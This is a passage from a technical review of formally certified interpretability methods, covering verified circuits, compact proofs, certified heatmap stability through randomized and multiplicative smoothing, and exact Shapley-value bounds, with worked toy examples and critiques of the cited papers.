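|network's score at z − circuit's score at z| ≤ t for every z in the balls

where t is a tolerance that the user chooses.

For patching robustness, the circuit half stays on a reference image x while the full network runs on a varying input z. The encoding copies the full network's activations at z into the overwritten components of the circuit half. The verifier must prove that the circuit's score stays within t of the network's score at x for every z in the ball. The network actually produces these replacement values on inputs in the ball, whereas it might never set all the overwritten components to zero. An encoding with three branches can certify both properties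 at once.

Duplicating components creates slack, much as units a and b do. Separate intervals for the toy network and an exact copy of it would both put the predicted class's score between 2.5 and 4.5. These intervals would allow the two scores to differ by up to 2, although they are always equal. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, which can remove such slack by branching.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

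The standard search starts with the full network and removes a component whenever the verifier proves that the rest still passes. This resembles freeing input features one at a time, except that adding a component can break a circuit, while a sufficient subset of features stays sufficient when it grows. In the toy network, {h} reproduces the margin exactly, but {a, h} does not, because nothing cancels a. With a tolerance below 2, the search stops at {a, b, h} because removing any one unit changes the margin by up to 2, even though removing a and b together changes nothing.

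Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels of minimality for circuits that pass the test:

- Quasi-minimal: removing some particular component makes the circuit fail.
- Locally minimal: removing any single component makes it fail.
- Subset-minimal: removing any group of components makes it fail.
- Cardinally minimal: no passing circuit has fewer components.

They illustrate these kinds of minimality with six units whose outputs are combined by XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Unit v1 copies the input x2, units v2 and v3 both copy x1, units v4 and v5 both compute x1 XOR x2, and v6 is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x2. The circuit {v1} is cardinally minimal, {v2, v4} is subset-minimal, and {v1, v2, v3} is only locally minimal because v2 and v3 can be removed together without changing the output. Their example of a merely quasi-minimal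 circuit, v1 to v5, is wrong, since removing any one of the five units changes the output. All six units together are a correct example, because v6 can be removed without changing the output but v1 can't.

A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit using a number of queries that grows logarithmically with the number of components. Finding a locally minimal circuit may require repeated passes, so the number of queries can grow quadratically. A single pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a passing circuit fail.

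Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds for circuits with both kinds of robustness, given two premises. First, the region that supplies replacement values must contain the input region. Second, if one input gives some components certain values and another input gives other components certain values, a single input must be able to produce all those values together. The toy network violates the second premise because a and b are always equal. Most deep networks probably violate it too, because the activations of an early layer determine those of later layers, so an early layer's values from one image will rarely occur together with a later layer's values from another.

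Under the same premises, the duality that helps find smallest sufficient subsets also gives a lower bound on the size of any passing circuit. Groups of components whose removal breaks the behaviour take the place of contrastive sets. In tests on 50 digit images, no circuit was smaller than this bound and some matched it. The theory predicts this result, but it is weak evidence that the premises hold.

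### Certified and sampled circuits compared

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on three image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network that predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images. Each circuit had to work for three images, all from the same class for the classifiers. The table compares circuits certified for input robustness with circuits found by checking only the three images. "Robust" is the share of circuits that a verifier later proved to stay within the tolerance throughout the balls.

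| Network | Components | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

(Hadad and colleagues give the digit network 31 neurons, but its layers have 13, 11 and 10, and their own percentages use 34.)

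All the certified circuits are robust by construction and only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The sampled search took less than a second, but it tested no perturbed images. The comparison shows that agreement on three images often fails to extend to perturbed versions of them. It doesn't show how a search that sampled or attacked perturbed images would have done. Hadad and colleagues write that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break sampled circuits, which is too strong, since 73.7% of the sampled circuits on CIFAR-10 were robust when each pixel could shift by 0.007.

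The size of a certified circuit depends heavily on the size of the region. For digits, raising the radius from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the average circuit from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, or 85% of the network. Circuit size also depends on what the circuit must preserve, as in the toy network. At a radius of 0.01, certified digit circuits averaged 12.0 neurons when they had to preserve half of the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, 15.8 when they had to keep the correct class's score within 2, and 28.1 when they had to keep every score within 4.

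In the patching tests, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages were robust. Certified circuits for digits were smaller than those found with zeros (17.0 neurons versus 20.0), presumably because activations from nearby images disturb the network less than zeros do. On CIFAR-10, the certified circuits took an hour and a half each and kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they hardly narrow down where the computation happens. The robustness figures for CIFAR-10 also exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

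### When understanding shortens a proof

A certified circuit identifies components that are sufficient for a behaviour, but does not show what they compute. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) start from a description of the model's algorithm and test it by using it in a proof.

Plain intervals needed nine separate bounds to prove that the toy network's prediction cannot change. Someone who notices that a and b are copies can replace 2a − 2b with zero and get the exact bound of −0.5 in one step.

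Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head, which determines how much the network draws on each number. The researchers found that the head gives any number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, and then copies what it attends to. Using this description, they wrote programs that compute a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all possible sequences from its weights. They proved that each program's bound is valid for any network of this type. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations its program performs.

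| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path from input to output separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a tighter way of adding bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The proof with 2^25 operations is about four million times shorter than running every sequence. It is shorter because the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain at most three different numbers. The even shorter proofs don't check those simpler sequences one by one. Wherever the description leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst possible value. This is a stricter test than patching with zeros or averages.

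If a description is vague, the proof has to check more cases, and if it is inaccurate, the proof has to allow for larger errors, which lowers the bound. The length of the proof and the tightness of the bound can therefore serve together as a measure of understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

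Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Several of their proofs approximate the attention pattern by a single direction, which corresponds to the size of the number. Among proofs of the same kind, bounds were tighter for networks where this approximation was more accurate. The relationship was moderate, explaining 41% of the variation in the clearest case.

The measure is less reliable when proofs differ in length. Across all the strategies, those that used more understanding gave weaker accuracy bounds, because a shorter description normally discards some detail. A weak bound is therefore evidence of a poor explanation only if the competing proof is about as short.

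Small errors can also make a bound weak even if the description of the algorithm is good. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices. Approximating their product by one direction causes little error, but approximating each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gives an error bound orders of magnitude too large. The proof then establishes almost nothing about accuracy. Gross and colleagues generally take weak bounds as a sign of incomplete understanding, but they also suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. In that case, the bound would stay weak however well someone understood the algorithm.

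The bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The programs in the last two rows of the table differ only in how they add two bounds. By Gross and colleagues' measure, they leave about the same amount of the network unexplained, but one proves twice the accuracy of the other. Knowing which quantities barely vary suggested the better method, so this skill is not entirely separate from understanding the network.

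### Several circuits, one network

Méloux and colleagues ask whether the tests used in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, tried every possible circuit, and found 85 that made no errors on the test data. They then interpreted each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. These interpretations can describe quite different algorithms, such as computing XOR as "at least one input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

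When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but did not generally make the explanation unique. The researchers also found 3,209 circuits that passed in part of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that these networks are far from a large language model, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

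Their tests used sampled inputs, so certification over continuous regions would probably eliminate some of these circuits. But Hadad and colleagues' XOR example shows that certification can leave more than one. Of the 64 subsets of the example's six units, 16 give the right output on every possible input. Five of these are subset-minimal: {v1} and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. All 16 also pass the patching test with zero tolerance, because the units outside them always cancel to 0, whichever input supplies their values. The test already covers every input and every replacement, so a better verifier would not eliminate any of the 16.

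Choosing the smallest circuit leaves only {v1} in this example, but the network runs all six units, and nothing in its behaviour marks v1 as the real mechanism and the pair v2 and v4 as a by-product. Circuits can also tie for smallest. If a network computed x2 in two identical units and combined them with OR, either unit alone would be a smallest circuit under patching with zeros. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra component justifies rejecting an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one.

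Looking for the smallest circuit can hide the mechanism. For the toy network's margin, the smallest circuit is {h}, which is also the smallest circuit of the simpler network without a and b. The larger, locally minimal circuit {a, b, h} shows that the original network has parts the simpler one lacks.

A proof about a specific intervention shows the difference more directly. Switching off b alone in the original network raises the margin at (1, 1) from −0.5 to 1.5 and changes the prediction, but the simpler network has no such unit to switch off. Proofs about internal components therefore close part of the gap, because they establish the effect of changing a stated part of the network.

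The certificates don't establish that a circuit is *the* algorithm the network uses. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic alternative in which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network, so several circuits can be acceptable at once. The 16 certificates in the XOR example are also compatible, as long as each is taken to show only that its units are enough when the others are overwritten.

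### The distance to deployed language models

The certified networks are tiny. Hadad and colleagues' digit classifier has 10,479 parameters, and their traffic-sign classifier, the largest of the four, has about 273,000, judging by its layer sizes. The transformers that pick the largest of four numbers have about 8,300. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion, roughly 640,000 times as many as the traffic-sign classifier.

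Dividing a large model into a few coarse components would reduce the number of queries, but each query would still have to cover the whole model at least twice. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to scale as verifiers improve, though they note that transformers remain very hard to verify.

Compact proofs avoid some of this computation. For transformers that pick the largest of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that running every sequence would take about 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. One of their proofs established an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. But this task has a known algorithm, and these transformers have only one layer and lack the feed-forward blocks found in ordinary language models. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach can scale to larger models, and say much depends on whether researchers can understand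 those models in enough detail to write the proofs.

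## Certified stability of an explanation

A certificate of sufficiency covers the explanation of one input and doesn't establish what the explanation of a slightly different input would look like. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) cites many earlier studies showing that invisible changes to an image can drastically alter its heatmap while the prediction stays the same. A user who gets two very different heatmaps for photographs that look identical has reason to distrust both.

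An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes little. Fel and colleagues measure this for an explanation method g by the largest change within a distance r of the input x:

Stability(x, g) = max over z with |z − x| ≤ r of |g(x) − g(z)|

Despite the name, lower values mean a more stable explanation.

A program that returns the same heatmap for every image is provably stable, with a perfect 0 at any radius, but its heatmap contains no information about the network. If the network's behaviour changes sharply, a faithful explanation must change too. In the toy network, h = ReLU(1 + d2) has a kink at d2 = −1. Just above −1, raising d2 raises the margin by the same amount, while just below it, small changes to d2 have no effect. An explanation of this local behaviour that is identical on both sides must be wrong on at least one. Averaging the two explanations would make the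 result more stable, but it would give d2 half its true effect above −1 and a nonexistent effect below it.

### EVA's stability theorem

Fel and colleagues prove that EVA's score, the drop in the largest margin when a group of features is fixed, has limited instability. They assume that each class score is L-Lipschitz, which means that moving the input by a distance t changes the score by at most L·t. If ε is the radius of the perturbation set, their theorem gives

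Stability(x, EVA) ≤ 4L(ε + r)

This bound is looser than necessary. At r = 0 the input doesn't move, so the score can't change, but the bound is still 4Lε.

A more direct argument removes ε. The margin is the difference between two class scores, so it changes by at most 2Lr when the input moves from x to z. For every permitted change δ, the margin at z + δ therefore exceeds the margin at x + δ by at most 2Lr. It follows that the largest margin around z exceeds the largest margin around x by at most 2Lr, and the same holds with x and z exchanged. Fixing a group of features only removes some of the permitted changes, so the argument also works for the second maximum. EVA's exact score is the difference between the two maxima, which gives

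change in the score ≤ 2Lr + 2Lr = 4Lr

Both arguments require x and z to have the same predicted class and apply to one score at a time. For a map of 144 scores compared by Euclidean distance, the direct argument gives a bound 12 times as large as its bound for a single score.

Neither stability bound covers the scores that EVA computes from a verifier's bounds. Suppose the toy network's other class also receives 1,000·(a − b), which is always zero because a and b are always equal. Neither class score can change by more than about 2.24 per unit of distance, so with ε = 1 and r = 0.1 the two stability bounds are about 9.8 and 0.9. The exact score of feature 1 is 0 at both (0, 0) and (0.1, 0). With separate intervals, however, its score is 1,002 at the first input and 1,102.2 at the second, a change of about 100 that comes entirely from slack in the verifier's bounds.

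The theorem also requires a value for L. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that this value is often intractable to compute for a real network. A common workaround is to build a new function that is smooth by construction.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a more stable one without inspecting its weights. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input and runs the classifier. After repeating this many times, it returns the most frequent class.

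The result is stable because moving the input a short distance also moves the cloud of noisy inputs around it, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. If a class receives a share p of the cloud around x, its share around x + δ is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ )

With two classes, the majority stays the same as long as this share is above one half, which holds for every δ shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). With more classes, the certified radius is

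R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where p_A is a lower bound on the leading class's share and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's.

In the toy network with σ = 1, noise around (0, 0) keeps d2 below the class boundary at 1.5 with probability 0.933, so the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.933) = 1.5. This equals the Euclidean distance to the nearest input where the prediction can change, a distance that interval propagation could not find. They are equal because the class boundary is a straight line. With a curved boundary, the smoothed classifier can differ from the original and the certificate usually has some slack.

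*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the method as converting probabilities under noise into a deterministic guarantee over the ball. This is true if the probabilities are known, but in practice a program has to estimate them from samples and use confidence bounds, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. If 93 of 100 noisy inputs keep the toy network's prediction, the true share is at least about 0.816 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius drops from 1.5 to 0.9. The guarantee still covers every point in the smaller ball, but with a 0.1% risk that the noise samples were misleading.

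The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original classifier may still change its prediction inside the ball. The noise level is a trade-off because too little noise gives a weak certificate and too much makes the classes hard to distinguish.

### Certifying single pixels

Earlier certificates for heatmaps mostly bounded a single number per image, such as the overlap between the highest-ranked pixels before and after a change. Anani and colleagues certify pixels individually by treating the heatmap as a segmentation, in which a program gives every pixel a label. Street scenes might have labels such as "road" and "car", whereas here the labels are "important" and "unimportant". The procedure is:

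1. Add Gaussian noise to the image and compute a heatmap for the noisy copy.
2. Label the top K% of its pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Repeat this for n noisy copies.
4. Certify a pixel's label if the samples establish, with confidence 1 − α, that its probability under the noise exceeds a threshold τ. Otherwise abstain.

Every certified pixel has the same radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(τ). With the defaults σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. The sampling defaults are n = 100 and α = 0.001, which corresponds to 99.9% confidence.

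A radius of 0.10 is small for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. If these values run from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, the ball allows about 650 of the 150,528 values to change by one step. Changing all of them by one step would require a radius of about 1.5. The noise is much larger, with a standard deviation of about 38 steps per value. The certificate therefore covers changes too small to see, for a map computed from visibly grainy images.

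The guarantee is also slightly weaker than Anani and colleagues state. They write that a certified label stays the same throughout the ball, but a label's probability can fall from just above 75% to just above 50% within the certified radius. It would still be the majority label, so a certified pixel can't switch from important to unimportant, but the program would abstain on that pixel if it ran on an image where the probability had fallen this far.

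Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images that two of the classifiers had labelled with high confidence. They computed heatmaps for the input pixels and for the network's last spatial layer, and enlarged the coarser last-layer maps to the size of the image. At the input, the most stable methods were RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Most gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels at the input. Certification rates were generally higher at the last layer, and they fell for most methods as the radius rose from 0.10 to 0.22.

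At the last layer of ResNet-18, the most stable methods were plain gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive gradients. They were stable because they produced nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image, much like the constant heatmap described above. To test whether the maps were informative, Anani and colleagues arranged four images of different classes in a square and measured how many of the certified important pixels fell in the image of the class being explained. These two methods did no better than chance. Deleting the pixels they marked still made the network's confidence drop steeply, which would normally count as evidence of faithfulness, but Anani and colleagues suspect that the grid pattern itself disrupted the images.

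Raising τ to 0.95 reduced the certification rate to zero for every method, including those with nearly constant maps, because 100 samples are too few to establish that threshold with 99.9% confidence. A label whose true probability is only 0.95 would still appear in all 100 samples with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, which exceeds the 0.1% allowed at that confidence level. A single pixel would need at least 135 samples.

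The certificate doesn't apply to the heatmap the user started with. A pixel can be among the top K% in most noisy copies but not in the original image, and the original heatmap may still be unstable. Certification can also take a lot of computation. RISE runs the network on 6,000 masked images for one heatmap, so 100 noisy copies require 600,000 runs.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies the same idea to circuit discovery, where a search selects components using a dataset of examples. It smooths the search so that the decision about each component is provably stable under a limited number of edits to the dataset. The certificate applies only to the smoothed search, so the circuit from the original search may still be unstable.

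### Adding features to a subset

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, use "stable" in a different sense. Their explanation is a set of features, and they run the network on the image with all other features set to zero. The set is stable if restoring any of the others leaves the prediction unchanged. In one of their examples, a network correctly predicts "goldfish" from the top 25% of an image's patches, but adding one more patch changes the prediction to "axolotl".

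A stable set in this sense is a sufficient subset for a particular perturbation set, in which every feature outside the subset either keeps its value or becomes zero. With n features, of which k are in the explanation, there are 2^(n−k) combinations to check, so Xue and colleagues certify two weaker properties. Incremental stability with radius r means that adding up to r features to the explanation doesn't change the prediction. Decremental stability with radius r means that removing up to r features outside the explanation from the full image doesn't change the prediction.

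Their method, multiplicative smoothing or MuS, keeps each feature with probability λ, sets it to zero otherwise, and averages the network's class probabilities over many such masks. Restoring a feature affects only the masks that keep it, so it changes each averaged probability by at most λ. The leading class's advantage over the runner-up can therefore shrink by at most 2λ per feature, which gives

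r = (leading probability − runner-up probability) / 2λ

For incremental stability, both probabilities come from the image that contains only the explanation, and for decremental stability, from the full image. Adding Gaussian noise to the mask would not work in the same way, because it could partly reveal hidden features.

Suppose λ is 1/8, the advantage is 0.5, and the explanation contains 16 of 64 patches. Then r is 2, and the certificate covers all 1,176 ways of adding one or two patches. Xue and colleagues choose the masks so that 64 runs of the network give the average exactly, so this guarantee, unlike the pixel certificates, has no sampling error.

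The radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ), because the advantage is at most 1. A certificate for even one feature therefore requires λ ≤ 1/2, so the network has to work with at least half of the features missing on average. For this reason, Xue and colleagues trained their networks further on masked inputs. Accuracy still fell as λ decreased, especially for the convolutional network ResNet50. The certificate applies to the retrained and smoothed network. It is probably conservative, since attacks on 250 images often failed to change the prediction even when they could alter up to half of the features.

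### Allowing some exceptions

Jin and colleagues drop the requirement that every addition preserve the prediction. They define the stability rate as the share of all additions of up to r features that preserve it. A program can estimate this share by sampling additions at random. To be within ε of the true rate with confidence 1 − δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples, where ε and δ are now the allowed error and the chance of failure. Jin and colleagues set both to 0.1, so 150 samples are enough, however many features the input has. The method works on any network without smoothing, so the certificate applies to the network the user started with.

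The guarantee is weaker in return, like the precision guarantee for Anchors. In Jin and colleagues' image experiments, an explanation contains 49 of 196 patches. Suppose that adding one particular patch from the other 147 always changes the prediction. Only about 2.7% of the possible additions of up to four patches include it, so the stability rate is about 97%, even though adding that patch alone changes the prediction.

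Jin and colleagues also describe a way to certify "hard" stability, in which no addition changes the prediction. If all the sampled additions preserve the prediction, they conclude that a random addition changes it with probability at most ε. With 150 successes and 90% confidence, that probability is at most about 1.5%. For additions of up to four patches, this allows about 290,000 exceptions among 19.2 million possibilities, so it doesn't establish hard stability as they define it.

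Jin and colleagues report that their method "certifies more" than MuS because it still gives useful figures at radii where MuS can't certify anything. But a MuS certificate rules out every exception for a smoothed network, while theirs estimates how common exceptions are for the original network. Their figures are more useful for comparing explanation methods. On image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates and a random choice of patches had the lowest, but the differences were less clear on a language model. An attacker who chooses which patch to add needs only one exception, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that statistical certificates may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

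## Exact bounds on Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his values in the early 1950s to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. When researchers use them as attributions, the players are the input features and the payoff is the network's output. The definition gives each feature one exact number, so a program can prove bounds on the attribution itself, whereas a stability certificate only limits how much an attribution changes from one input to the next.

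### The formula and the value function

Let v(S) be the network's output when only the features in the set S are "present". With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = sum over all S without i of [ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the weight of S, the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one other feature, and 1/3 for the set of both others. The second bracket is feature i's contribution to S, the change in the output when i joins the features in S.

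The rule v is called the value function. The analyst must choose it because a network needs a number for every feature, even those treated as absent. Absent features usually take their values from a baseline, which can be a single reference input, such as an all-black image (a "zero baseline"), or many data rows used in turn, with the outputs averaged (the "marginal" value function).

The choice matters even in the toy network. These are the exact Shapley values for its margin at (0, 0):

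| Source of the absent features | Value of d1 | Value of d2 |
|---|---|---|
| The input (1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| The input (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| The input (0, 0), a zero baseline | 0 | 0 |
| The average over all inputs in the original set | 0 | 0 |

Only d2 affects the margin, yet its Shapley value can be negative, positive or zero. It is zero in the third row because the reference equals the input, and in the last row because the increases and decreases in the margin cancel.

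### Bounding many combinations at once

Computing Shapley values exactly for a neural network is #P-hard, which researchers regard as harder than NP-hard. The obvious method runs the network on every combination of present and absent features, and 60 features have 2^60 combinations. *Verified SHAP*, by Boetius and colleagues, introduces VeriSHAP, an algorithm that groups the combinations into branches instead. In each branch, some features are always present, some are always absent, and the rest can be either.

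For each branch, a verifier computes lower and upper bounds on the feature's contribution that hold for every combination in the branch. Verifiers work on ranges of real numbers, so the program lets each undecided feature vary continuously from absent (0) to present (1). This range includes inputs where a feature's value is a blend of its original and replacement values, which no combination produces. Including these inputs could loosen the bounds a lot, but on three small datasets Boetius and colleagues found that nearly all the slack came from the bounding method.

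The program then adds up the bounds, weighting each branch by the total weight of its combinations in the Shapley formula. If s features other than i are decided and r of them are included, the weight is

1 / ( (s + 1) · C(s, r) )

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from s. This is the probability that, in a random order, the r included features come before feature i and the other s − r decided features come after it. The program can therefore weight a branch without listing its combinations.

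Suppose the program splits once, on some feature j. Each of the two branches has s = 1 and so a weight of 1/2. If the contribution of feature i lies in [0.2, 0.6] when j is included and in [0, 0.2] when j is excluded, then

lower bound: 0.2/2 + 0/2 = 0.1

upper bound: 0.6/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.4

The Shapley value is therefore between 0.1 and 0.4, so it must be positive.

To narrow the range, the program next splits the branch that adds the most to its width, which here is the one that includes j. If it splits on a feature k, the part that also includes k has a weight of 1/3 and the part that excludes k has a weight of 1/6. If the contribution bounds for these two parts are [0.4, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.3], the Shapley value lies between about 0.17 and 0.32.

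If the splitting continues long enough, each branch contains a single combination and the result is exact. It can be exact much sooner if the contribution is the same throughout a branch. In a linear model, for example, a feature's contribution doesn't depend on which others are present, so linear bounds give its exact Shapley value without any splits. The published program bounds v instead of the contributions so that it can use the same branches for all features. As a result, it can finish a branch early only if v itself is constant there.

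### Slack that the user can see

Slack can raise or lower EVA's scores without the user noticing. In VeriSHAP, it widens the range, but the true value stays inside it. If the range is [0.1, 0.4] and the program reports the midpoint, 0.25, the error cannot exceed 0.15.

In the toy network, with absent features taken from (1, 1), the bounds from plain intervals without splits are −1 to 1 for the Shapley value of d1 and −5 to 3 for that of d2. These ranges are too wide to be useful, but a user can see that from the ranges themselves, whereas EVA's interval scores for the same network, 2 and 1, did not show how loose the bounds behind them were. With one split for each feature, the Shapley bounds narrow to the exact values, 0 and −1.

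### How far the method reaches

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, an optimised program that tries every combination. They trained small networks on tabular data and used a marginal value function with 100 data rows. The times below are medians over ten inputs, with a limit of 600 seconds. "Within 10%" means the distance from the midpoint to either bound is at most 10% of the network's output.

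| Dataset | Features | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German (credit) | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Default (credit cards) | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
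| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

ExactSHAP was faster on the two smallest problems but ran out of memory on the rest. VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2^25 combinations, about 34 million, and bounds within 10% for up to 2^60.

The 2^60 result gives a range of plus or minus 10%, which might not show whether a typical feature's value is positive. If 60 features shared the output equally, each would have a value of about 1.7% of it. More time narrows the range, to plus or minus 1.13% after 400 seconds on one Sonar input.

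VeriSHAP failed to find tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features: hepatitis C (28), lung cancer (56) and online news (58). The complexity of the network's function matters more than the number of features or the size of the network, neither of which explains these failures. The lung cancer network, for example, has only 8 hidden units, compared with 64 in the Sonar network. A user can get an early warning from the width of the first bounds, which correlated strongly with the number of branches the program later needed.

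Boetius and colleagues also trained networks with between 1 and 32,768 hidden units on the mushroom data, and found that running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. They point out that these networks probably learned similar decision boundaries, so larger networks with more complicated boundaries could take much longer.

In the image example, a handwritten 2 was divided into 64 blocks, and VeriSHAP computed each block's exact Shapley value for the class "4" score. This took 34 seconds, although there are 2^64 combinations of blocks. The paper attributes the speed to v being constant across many of these combinations. The zero baseline probably helped a great deal, because a block that is already black looks the same whether it is present or absent. If 30 of the 64 blocks were black, only 2^34 different images would remain. The result therefore doesn't show that the method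 could handle 64 blocks that all matter.

Most users estimate Shapley values by sampling combinations of features, which introduces error. On the mushroom, default and auto data, the estimators KernelSHAP and TreeMSR were less accurate than VeriSHAP, even when Boetius and colleagues gave them as many samples as their graphics processor's memory allowed. A single run of an estimator was much faster than VeriSHAP but gave no indication of its error. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to measure the spread of its estimates took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, while VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 25 seconds.

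Researchers can also use exact values to test the estimators. LeverageSHAP, a newer estimator, was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets. A good estimator is still the practical choice for a user who needs only a rough answer.

The "exact" values in the table are exact only for the 100 data rows that Boetius and colleagues used. A different 100 rows would define a different value function, with its own exact Shapley values.

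### Irrelevant features with large values

Huang and Marques-Silva argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that even exact values can mislead. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient subset. Irrelevant features are the ones called dispensable earlier. One of their examples is a function that returns x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0. Every feature is 0 or 1, and v averages over all values of the absent features.

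| Input | Output | Minimal sufficient subsets | Shapley values of x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | {x1, x2} | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | {x1, x2} and {x2, x3} | 0, 3/8, 1/8 |

For the first input, x3 is irrelevant because the function does not depend on it when x1 is 1, yet x3 has a Shapley value of 1/8. For the second input, x1 is relevant but has a Shapley value of 0.

An irrelevant feature can also outrank relevant ones. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) give a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with this property exist for any number of features that is four or more.

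Suppose a function returns 1 if x1 is 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1, and returns 0 otherwise. At (0, 0, 0, 0) it returns 0. Changing x2, x3 or x4 alone changes the output, so every sufficient subset must contain all three. Holding those three at 0 fixes the output whatever x1 is, so x1 is irrelevant. But its Shapley value is 33/192 (about 0.17), which is larger in magnitude than the −23/192 (about −0.12) of each of the other three.

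The large value comes from inputs unlike the one being explained. If nothing is known about the other features, learning that x1 is 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, but once x2, x3 and x4 are known to be 0, learning x1 changes nothing. The Shapley value averages over both situations, whereas relevance depends on whether x1 is ever needed to determine the output.

Huang and Marques-Silva searched Boolean functions with three and four features and describe such problems as not at all uncommon. Their search weights all inputs equally and covers only very small functions, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur in trained networks.

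### Whether the two measures answer the same question

One defence is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things, so a disagreement between them is not an error in either. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) raises this objection to its own argument and replies that a feature can be of paramount importance to a prediction and still get a value of 0. It finds no meaning for such a value that would keep it from misleading people. It also quotes earlier work that promoted Shapley values on the grounds that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0.

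The defence is mathematically correct. Shapley's axiom gives a feature a value of 0 if adding it never changes v(S), for any S. In the four-feature example, x1 changes v(S) for some sets, so its value of 0.17 doesn't violate the axiom. But the critics are right about how people read the numbers, because "no influence on the prediction" sounds like a claim about this input, while v averages over many others. A user can use the Shapley value to learn how each feature moved the expected output from its average to its present value, but should not use it to learn which features fixed the class.

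*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, and advises against such explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. The impossibility theorem discussed earlier rules out a third use, predicting the effect of a small change in a feature, because even exact values can't guarantee an answer. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the critiques and say they aim to compute the values, not to defend their foundations.

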